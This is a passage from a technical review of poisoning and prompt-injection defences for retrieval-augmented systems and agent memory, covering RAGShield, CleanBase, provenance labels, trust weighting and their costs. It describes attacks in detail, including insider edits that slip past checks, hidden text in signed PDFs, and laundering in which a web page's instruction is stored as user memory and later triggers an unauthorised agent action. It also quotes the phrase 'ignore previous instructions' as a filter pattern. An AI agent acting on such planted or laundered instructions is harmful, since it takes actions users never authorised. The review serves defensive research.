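The second claim is also narrow, because a signature shows only that somebody used the right key or release process. SLSA (2026) describes an attack on TanStack, a collection of open-source programming libraries. The attacker planted malicious files that TanStack's own release process later loaded. The attacker then took an access token from that process's memory and published 84 malicious packages. The packages' attestations pointed to the correct repository and workflow.

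Software can't reliably check the third claim from the text either. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this by adding 360 false statements to an agent's memory, about 1.2% of its contents. One of them gave a user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 when it was 20. The system's screening rejected none of the 360 statements, although it caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a separate test. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Every false statement was accurately labeled as coming through an untrusted channel, but a true statement from the same channel would have had the same label.

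### Insiders who can sign or edit

In the tests of RAGShield, signatures alone did nothing to stop attackers who held valid keys. Patil argues that signatures still help because they let an investigator identify the insider afterwards, and he counts this as part of the defence:

$$P_{\text{defence}}=D+(1-D)\,F$$

If the content checks catch 60% of attacks ($D$) and the attacker is later identified in 50% of the remaining cases ($F$), then 80% of attacks are either caught or traced to the attacker. But the checks prevent only 60% of attacks, and users may already have received wrong answers in the other cases. A stolen key could also lead the investigator to the wrong person.

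RAGShield did worst when the insider edited documents already in the database. Patil replaced 20 passages with versions that changed one number, such as 1788 to 1789. This attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions because the content checks examine only new documents. Running the checks on replacements might not have helped much, because RAGShield's contradiction check treats pairs with a similarity above 0.92 as copies and ignores them. The altered passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals.

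A hash would reveal such a change immediately, but RAGShield checks hashes only when documents arrive. Patil proposes three remedies, none of which he tested:

- **Pinned hashes.** The operator stores each document's hash at deployment and investigates any later mismatch. The insider must not be able to edit the list of hashes.
- **Repeated verification.** The operator regularly compares documents with an authoritative source. This could catch a false number that an insider had signed, but a company's own refund policy may have no independent copy to compare it with.
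- **Change control.** Every change needs a new attestation. This separates approved updates from unexplained ones, but an insider with signing rights can approve a false update.

Pinning hashes also preserves any poison already in the database. When Patil poisoned part of the database beforehand, attack success levelled off at 12.9%, which he attributes to the checks still working. But undefended attacks in his main tests succeeded no more than 13% of the time, so the checks may have stopped helping. The experiment was also small. With 5% of the database poisoned, there were 11 poisoned documents, and the confidence intervals imply that four of about 70 attacks succeeded. Even so, operators should audit a database before pinning its hashes.

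### Does signing most of the database help?

Under Patil's theorem, an outsider's success rate falls in proportion to the share of documents that are signed. If 99% are signed and an attack would otherwise succeed 97% of the time, its success rate is at most 1% of 97%, or about 1%.

An attacker can still poison a database when 99% of its entries are signed. In the Natural Questions database, which has 2,681,468 entries, the unsigned 1% would be about 26,800. PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, so attacking 100 questions takes 500 texts, less than 2% of the unsigned part. The search still ranks entries by similarity, so signing the other 99% does not lower the poisoned texts' rank. The five texts for a question can still fill the five places in the prompt, and the attack could succeed nearly 97% of the time.

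The limit doesn't make sense for a search, which picks the closest documents rather than random ones. The outsider's attack fails if the system rejects every new unsigned document, no matter how many older documents lack signatures, but if the system accepts new unsigned documents, a handful may be enough for the attack to succeed.

An attacker may need fewer than five texts, since AuthChain plants only one. Patil himself cites an attack in which ten passages, 0.04% of the collection, achieved 98.2% retrieval success.

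RAGShield's trust scores offer better protection than the theorem. An unsigned text with a similarity of 0.90 and a trust score of 0.1 gets a final score of 0.09. An agency publication with a trust score of 0.8 needs a similarity of only about 0.11 to beat it. This should keep out poisoned texts that are unsigned wherever enough signed documents exist, but the drawback is that it nearly excludes unsigned sources altogether.

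### Text that the signer can't see

A person can also sign a document without seeing all the text that software will extract from it. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tried 19 ways of hiding or altering text in Word, web and PDF files. They tested these attacks on five data loaders, the programs that extract text for a RAG system, and succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. They also reported high success rates on six complete systems, including NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

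If a manager signs a supplier's PDF after seeing nothing wrong with it, the signature also covers any hidden text, so an attacker doesn't need to break the cryptography. RAGShield is meant to remove hidden text before hashing, but in the implementation notes Patil mentions removing only zero-width characters. RAGShield's perfect result against hidden text is therefore weak evidence that it would stop other techniques, such as hidden PDF layers. A safer procedure would show the signer the extracted text exactly as the database will store it.

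### How untrusted text gains better standing

Agents create a further problem because they rewrite what they read. Laundering happens when an agent or a tool repeats untrusted text in a way that gives it better standing than its source deserves. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways this can happen:

- An agent summarises an untrusted page in its own words, and the system treats the summary as the agent's own note.
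- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker wrote, and the system gives that text the tool's level of trust.
- An attacker plants the same claim in several untrusted places, so it appears to have independent support.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first. A web page contains an instruction for an agent to resume a certain workflow when it sets up monitoring in future. The agent stores the instruction as "user workflow memory", and in a later session it appears to have come from the user.

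In one test, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the memories. It made 99% of the malicious observations look like user history, an established workflow or a confirmation, but only 8% led to the unauthorised action. Counting only successful attacks would therefore have missed most of the laundered memories. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines a similar problem within a single session, when software condenses a conversation that has grown too long.

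Language models can also treat repetition as independent support. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on sets of five pages about invented facts. All the pages in a set relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of the 100 cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%, and they still accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that had independent primary sources.

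Their experiment with GPT-4o, an older model, shows how a correct judgement can get lost between steps. When they asked it directly about the sources, it judged 97 of the 100 cases correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict as a label reduced that number to three.

### Louck's theorem

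Louck asks which kinds of defence can survive laundering. The theorem ranks memories by their authority to cause an action, with untrusted content at the bottom, the agent's own notes above it, and trusted tools and users at the top. A defence $D$ assigns one of these levels to each memory $x$. The defence is malleable if some series of laundering steps $\tau$ can raise that level without genuine approval:

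$$D(\tau(x))>D(x)$$

The theorem has three parts:

1. A defence is malleable if it decides from a memory's content, or from links between memories that can be worked out from their content. An attacker can get untrusted text into memory, have the agent paraphrase it, and wait for the agent to act on the paraphrase.
2. The system must record a memory's origin when it writes the memory. Without this step, an untrusted memory can cause a harmful action.
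3. Recording the origin is sufficient if everything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted. The agent may act on such text only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

Louck proved these results for a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, using a program that checked every state the model could reach (3,270 states for the third part). A further computer check and an argument by hand extend the third part towards systems of any size, but Louck leaves a full computer-checked proof for future work.

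Louck also tested five approaches on eight language models. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Approach | Untrusted text stored directly | Laundered text |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Trust based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Links showing what each memory came from | 0% | 47% |
| Controls that assume stored memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Origin recorded at writing and inherited | 0% | 0% |

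The content-based rule in this comparison was easy to fool because it accepted a memory if any supporting text looked harmless or two texts agreed. Louck therefore also tested a language model as a judge, varying how suspicious a memory had to look before the judge blocked it. The only setting that stopped every laundering attack also blocked every legitimate action. When the judge allowed all legitimate actions, 26% of the attacks succeeded.

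These results support recording provenance, provided that the record doesn't depend on a model's guess about where a text came from. They also rest on the assumption that every origin label is correct when the system writes it. The label must come from an authenticated channel, such as a user's login or a verified tool, and the attacker must not be able to change it or control the user's approvals. Karunanidhi makes a similar assumption and cites Louck's work as a reason to take label integrity seriously.

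The theorem covers only consequential actions, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. It doesn't stop an assistant from telling a customer that the refund period is 180 days. Louck found that untrusted memories still often biased answers under every defence, including this one. The theorem therefore offers much less protection for an ordinary RAG system, whose main output is answers, than for an agent that makes payments.

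### Taking the lower of two trust scores

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) offers a way to combine a statement's origin with its content when deciding what to believe. Singh first built a component that estimates a statement's reliability from its wording, then wrote false statements in a confident style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified". The component gave these false statements an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged statements. Because Singh wrote both the component and the false statements, the result shows that an attacker can manipulate such a score, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed against a product in use.

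Singh's rule is to use whichever score is lower:

$$r=\min(\text{provenance trust},\ \text{content trust})$$

A statement's wording can lower its reliability score but can't raise it above its channel's trust score. A confident statement from a web channel with a trust score of 0.2 gets a reliability score of 0.2. A hesitant remark with a content score of 0.25 gets 0.25, even if its channel has a trust score of 0.9.

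The rule also resists repeated false claims. In a simulation, four trusted observations supported the correct value, and up to 50 observations from a channel with a trust of 0.2 supported a false one. The attack never succeeded in 400 trials at each level of repetition. Trusting the content alone failed after one false observation, and majority voting failed once there were ten.

The protection fails when a channel's trust, $r$, rises much above 0.5. If there are only two possible values, each observation multiplies the odds of the value it supports by $r/(1-r)$. At a trust of 0.5 that factor is 1, so repetition has no effect. At 0.6 it is 1.5, and 30 repetitions multiply the odds by about 190,000. In Singh's simulation, the defence held at any volume when trust was 0.5 or lower and failed when trust was above about 0.55. At 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so even a true statement lowers the odds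 of the value it supports, which is one reason the rule can block corrections.

The rule fails if a false statement from the web passes through a trusted tool and takes on the tool's higher score, a process called laundering. Laundering brought the attack success rate back to 100%. The rate fell to zero again when the statement kept the web's lower score. However, Singh didn't build software that could follow text through every tool and summary, and regards that tracking as the hard part of the defence.

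### When the labels are wrong

Xu and colleagues built a memory system that carries trust labels forward into summaries. Each claim in a summary gets the trust level of its least trusted source, so a web page's claims don't gain the user's authority when they are combined with the user's request. High-risk actions also need a recorded confirmation from the user. In their tests, the system blocked every unauthorised high-risk action when the labels were correct.

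They then corrupted the labels. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of the attacks succeed, and instead labelling 10% of the actions as less risky than they were let 11.2% succeed. Missing labels were safer, because the system treated them as untrusted. With 20% of the provenance labels missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that succeeded fell to 81%.

Requiring several sources to agree gives some protection against a compromised tool. When the system in Louck's tests required two trusted sources, one compromised source couldn't get a false value accepted, but two independent ones succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources reduced that to zero. Two compromised sources also succeeded 67% of the time when they shared an upstream provider and the system counted them separately. Counting them as one source stopped the attack, so an operator needs to know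 where each source gets its information.

A memory can have a correct origin label and still misstate what its source allowed. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) describe a case in which this happens without an attack. A buyer has permission to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from one supplier. A later amendment limits this to lunches, but a purchasing record with no authority to change the permission lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent copies that category into its memory and later approves an order for refreshments.

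In tests, agents that updated a structured memory step by step created false permission for as many as 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Agents acting on that false permission carried out the request 99% of the time. Provenance checks can miss such errors when a permission came from the right person but the memory records the wrong scope or expiry date. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates cut the average rate of unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3%, but in a smaller test, errors returned after two further updates.

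## What do the checks cost when nobody is attacking?

Poisoned entries are so rare that even a fairly accurate audit flags mostly benign ones. When Jin and colleagues ran CleanBase on Natural Questions, it wrongly flagged 1.8% of the 2,681,468 benign texts, or about 48,000. It also caught about 450 of the 500 texts planted by the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, so roughly one flag in a hundred was correct.

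*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives a general formula for precision, the share of flags that are correct:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

Here $p$ is the share of entries that are poisoned, $d$ is the share of those the detector catches, and $f$ is the false positive rate. In the Natural Questions test, $p$ was about 0.00019, $d$ was 0.904 and $f$ was 0.018, which gives a precision of 0.9%. Catching every poisoned text would raise precision only to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.017%, or one benign text in 5,900.

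Without an attack, CleanBase would probably have flagged about the same 48,000 texts, because 500 planted texts barely affect the mean and standard deviation that set its cut-off. The number of flags would have differed by only about 1%, so an operator couldn't use it to tell whether an attack had happened. Percentile alerts, like the default ones in Habler and colleagues' hub scanner, have the same weakness.

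### What a wrong deletion costs

Jin and colleagues reply that false alarms do little harm because large databases are redundant. If several texts contain the same fact, the system can still answer after losing one of them. They tested this on up to 500 ordinary questions per database, with no attack under way. CleanBase lowered average recall, the share of known relevant documents that the search returns, only from 53.9% to 53.6%.

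Those questions might not have depended on any deleted text, so Jin and colleagues also ran a harder test. They sampled benign texts that PromptGuard, DataSentinel or CleanBase had flagged, and had GPT-4o-mini write a question from each one. The last column below gives the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the system's answers and those of reference answers, multiplied by 100.

| Defence | Recall, ordinary questions | Recall, questions from flagged texts | Answer similarity, questions from flagged texts |
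|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 93.8% | 83.4 |
| CleanBase | 53.6% | 85.0% | 82.8 |
| TrustRAG | 44.5% | 64.1% | 74.8 |
| PromptGuard | 48.9% | 10.3% | 73.8 |

CleanBase did much better than TrustRAG, which often discards relevant texts. But the drop from 93.8% to 85.0% is hard to interpret. Each question in the harder test had one source text, so recall was zero whenever CleanBase had deleted that text, even if another text contained the answer. The drop therefore depends mostly on how many of the sampled texts CleanBase had flagged. PromptGuard had wrongly flagged many of the other sampled texts, but CleanBase had left them in the database.

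Answer similarity is a better test of redundancy, and it fell by only 0.6 points with CleanBase, but it is a lenient measure. With PromptGuard, answer similarity was still 73.8 even though the search found the source text for only about one question in ten. A wrong answer of "180 days" would also score as very similar to a reference answer of "30 days".

The redundancy argument is more convincing for an encyclopaedia than for a company's own documents. CleanBase flags only texts with at least two close neighbours, which are more likely than most to repeat one another, but it removes the whole group. A company with three near-identical editions of its travel policy would lose all of them, including the one in force. Keeping one text from each group would preserve one edition of the policy, but it would also leave one planted text from each poisoned group. In the TrustRAG tests, a single PoisonedRAG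 text succeeded 73% of the time with no defence running.

### Quarantine and review

An operator can also quarantine flagged entries, excluding them from searches without deleting them. Mistakes are then easy to reverse, but users can't find wrongly flagged entries until somebody reviews them. At one minute each, 48,000 reviews would take 800 hours. Reviewing each group of linked texts together would reduce the work to at most about 16,000 decisions, since every group has at least three members.

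Whether to delete, review or ignore a flagged entry depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, set out a rule for this. They designed it for filters that run at query time, but the arithmetic also works for an audit. If $\rho$ is the cost of letting a poisoned text through divided by the cost of blocking a genuine one, and review isn't an option, the operator should block a text when its probability of being poisoned is at least

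$$\tau=\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

If letting a poisoned text through does 20 times as much harm as blocking a genuine one, blocking a text makes sense only when the chance that it is poisoned is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Only 0.9% of the texts CleanBase flagged in Natural Questions were poisoned, so deleting all of them makes sense only if the ratio of the two harms, $\rho$, is at least about 107. The ratio may well be that high for an encyclopaedia where losing one of several similar paragraphs does almost no harm. It is less likely to be that high for a hospital's dosage tables, where a missing entry can also do harm.

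When $\rho$ is 107, deleting a flagged text and leaving it in place have the same expected cost, roughly that of losing one genuine text. A review is worthwhile if it costs less than that. But the rule needs reliable probabilities, and Kumar and Sahaym found that their detector's probabilities became badly wrong when they changed the length of the poisoned texts.

Provenance records can shorten the review. Suppose 95% of the wrongly flagged texts come from signed sources that outsiders can't write to, and all the poison comes from outsiders. Reviewing only the flagged texts from other sources would leave about 2,400 false alarms and the same 450 poisoned texts, so about one flag in six would be correct. It would miss poison from insiders and poisoned text that has gained a trusted label through laundering.

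### False alarms at query time

A mistake at query time affects only one answer, but mistakes can be frequent, and researchers often don't report how frequent they are. Of 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use.

Kumar and Sahaym measured these rates themselves on general, medical, financial and legal texts, and timed each check on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The table includes DRS, which looks for unusual directions much as the check from Xian and colleagues does, and a check that uses a language model to look for contradictions between retrieved texts.

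| Check | Intended false positive rate | Measured false positive rate | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable wording (GPT-2) | 1% | 0.3% | 0.5 seconds |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% | 0.0004 seconds |
| RAGDefender | None set | 5.7% | 0.02 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | None set | 24.4% | 0.13 seconds |
| Contradictions between texts | None set | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

The search results in these tests also contained poisoned texts, so the rates could differ when nobody is attacking. The rates also varied greatly by subject. TrustRAG's first stage wrongly removed 1.4% of the medical texts but 66.5% of the financial ones. DRS's actual false positive rate was ten times the intended one, so an operator can't assume that a detector will match the rate they choose.

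### Running times

CleanBase took one minute to check the 57,638 texts in FiQA, compared with 13 minutes for PromptGuard and over ten hours for DataSentinel. If the program compares every pair of texts, the time grows roughly with the square of the number of texts. Natural Questions has about 47 times as many texts as FiQA, so it has about 2,200 times as many pairs, and comparing them at the same speed would take a day and a half. Jin and colleagues note that this comparison is the slowest part of CleanBase and that standard methods can speed it up.

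Query-time defences make users wait longer for every answer. In the same study, an ordinary RAG system took 8.4 seconds per question and TrustRAG took 19.9. ReliabilityRAG, which generates an answer from each retrieved text and compares the answers, took 162.9 seconds. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, on different hardware, ReliabilityRAG took 11.3 seconds, so times from different studies aren't comparable. GuardRAG took 7.7 seconds in those tests, but Jiao and colleagues give no time for an undefended system, so it isn't clear how much delay GuardRAG adds. GuardRAG used the fewest language-model tokens, about 408 per query compared with 1,466 to 1,979 for the other three defences, because it makes no extra model calls and shortens the prompt.

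Some defences find a harmful text by leaving out each retrieved text in turn and checking whether the answer changes. *RAGuard* (2026) describes one that needs an extra run of the model for every text, so a query with five texts takes six runs instead of one, and a query with ten takes 11. *RAGuard* suggests using the check only for high-stakes or low-confidence questions. If those were one question in 20, queries with five texts would take an average of 1.25 runs.

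### A trust weight that is too small or too large

A system can rank trusted sources higher instead of deleting or blocking anything. Karunanidhi measured the downside of this approach in August 2026, using an agent with Aegis, an open-source memory system. In the same experiment, an attack planted three false statements for each of 120 questions. All 360 passed screening, and they cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

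The screening did little harm to ordinary use. It refused 109 of 124,462 genuine conversation entries because they looked like leaked passwords, and none of them contained an answer the test needed. It flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks, while two existing detectors each flagged 42.8%. Either of those detectors could cause an agent that keeps notes on computer security to lose a large part of its memory.

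Since screening couldn't recognise the false statements, the ranking had to keep them out. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum, whose two main terms for this purpose are

$$\text{score}=w_s\cdot\text{similarity}+w_t\cdot\text{trust}$$

The trust value is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels. A trusted memory therefore starts with an advantage of $0.7\,w_t$. An untrusted memory outranks it only if its similarity to the question is higher by more than

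$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With the default weights, $w_s=0.60$ and $w_t=0.15$, this margin is 0.175. The planted statements exceeded it because they echoed the wording of the questions, which made their similarity about 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. For example, a genuine memory with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.300 + 0.105 = 0.405, while a planted one with a similarity of 0.82 scores 0.492. Accuracy with the default weights was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the 30.0% without trust weighting.

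Karunanidhi then changed the weights to $w_s=0.45$ and $w_t=0.35$, which raised the margin to 0.544. The genuine memory now scores 0.470 and the planted one 0.369. The table shows accuracy with this larger trust weight in three versions of the memory.

| Contents of the memory | No trust weighting | Larger trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the poison is untrusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Poison, plus many harmless untrusted memories | 31.7% | 70.0% |
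| No poison, but the needed evidence is untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

Karunanidhi treats 70.0% as an upper limit on the benefit, because excluding untrusted entries removed distractions as well as poison. About 19% of the memory was harmless but untrusted, and none of that 19% contained evidence for the answers.

In the last row, where nobody is attacking, the search returned the needed evidence for none of the 120 questions. The larger trust weight gives untrusted memories a disadvantage of 0.245, while similarity can contribute at most 0.45. An untrusted memory that answers the question, with a similarity of 0.90, scores 0.405. An unhelpful trusted memory with a similarity of only 0.40 scores 0.425 and ranks above it. Most conversations contain plenty of such trusted memories, so the trust weight kept all untrusted evidence out of the results. In 96% of its answers, the agent at least admitted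 that it didn't know.

A real memory would rarely hold all its useful evidence in untrusted entries. Karunanidhi argues that the loss would be proportional, so an agent with 10% of its evidence in untrusted entries would become unable to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. That is still a large loss for an agent whose main job is to read web pages or use tools.

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would work well, because one large enough to stop the poison would also exclude useful evidence. The experiment tried only two settings, so this conclusion rests mostly on the arithmetic. A small trust weight also failed in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), where using it alone gave the same results under poisoning as no defence. The whole defence added at most about 35 milliseconds to queries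 that took 1.9 seconds.

Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting the share of the results that untrusted memories may occupy, while reserving some room for them. Untrusted text then couldn't take over the prompt, but the system wouldn't exclude it entirely. Karunanidhi didn't build or test this. The size of the limit would matter a lot, because the three planted statements for each question took up only three of the 15 results. A limit of three would have let in all of them, and even a limit of one would have let in a false statement, which might have taken the only place available to useful untrusted evidence.

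### Filters that accept only approved sources

An operator can also exclude everything outside a list of approved documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested this on UK building regulations with 150 questions. LightRAG retrieves both text chunks and descriptions from a network of facts that a language model extracted from the documents.

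Without an attack, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but the result met He's standard by only 0.36 percentage points. A variant that handled the network of facts differently lost 32 points. Another layer, which checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer, lowered accuracy by up to 74 points without an attack. Under attack, it refused to answer 69% to 80% of the targeted questions. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a system has stopped answering, and He recommends always reporting the refusal rate with it.

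He also left a genuine amendment to the regulations off the approved list, as an operator might by mistake. Accuracy again showed no measurable loss, but only because the filter failed to keep the amendment out. It blocked the amendment's text chunks, but the wording still reached the model through the network's descriptions, which had no provenance labels, in 14 of the 16 cases that He could measure. The poison reached the model by the same route. A filter can therefore appear not to reduce accuracy because it is letting unapproved text through.

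Provenance rules can also make an agent gradually lose useful information. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) describes a system in which memories from outside documents expire after 20 sessions. If the agent merges such a memory with a trusted one, the result takes the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date. This limits how long poison can last, but a fact the user supplied could also expire if the agent has merged it with something from a web page. The agent can also ask the user for a detail instead of relying on a stored entry, which is safer but takes the user's time.

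### Four defences in ordinary conversations

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the cost of four defences for agent memory when there was no attack. The test used 255 questions about five long conversations from LoCoMo, a standard collection for testing memory, with each conversation cut to its first 150 turns. Bhowmik ran every setup three times, using the same language model for the agent and the defences.

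The sanitisation check blocks phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and the provenance check blocks turns that didn't come from the user. Anomaly detection uses a language model to judge whether each new turn looks suspicious before the agent stores anything from it. The reranker runs later, when the agent retrieves memories to answer a question, and uses a language model to decide whether to trust or drop each memory.

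| Defence | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 points | 0% | Nothing |
| Provenance check | +0.8 points | 0% | Nothing |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four | +4.7 points | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of retrieved memories |

None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, but the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 points, so the test could have missed a real loss of a point or two. Bhowmik doesn't count the gain of 4.7 points as a benefit, because blocking even one turn changes which memories the agent later creates. Accuracy on one conversation rose by nine points with the provenance check, even though the check hadn't blocked anything.

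The provenance result doesn't show that such checks are harmless in general. LoCoMo doesn't record where its turns came from, and the test treated them all as the user's, so the check could never block anything. An agent that stored web pages or tool results would give it far more to reject, as Karunanidhi's agent did.

An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the agent with the reranker had answered using a different language model from the undefended agent. In a new comparison, the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 were within the margin of error.

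Accuracy also didn't reflect how often the reranker withheld genuine information. It left at least one memory out of the prompt for 14.9% of questions. An annotator examined 50 of the dropped memories without knowing how the agent had answered, and Bhowmik settled four cases the annotator was unsure about. Only two of the 50 memories contained anything that justified dropping them. Of the other 48 drops, 26 removed something relevant to the question, and in three of those cases a correct answer became wrong.

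The reranker received each memory as a short extract, without the question or the conversation the memory came from. It evaluated the memory again at every retrieval, so it could repeat the same mistake, and it dropped each rejected memory 2.4 times on average. Bhowmik suggests giving the reranker the question and the original turn, which would use more tokens, but didn't test whether this would reduce mistakes.
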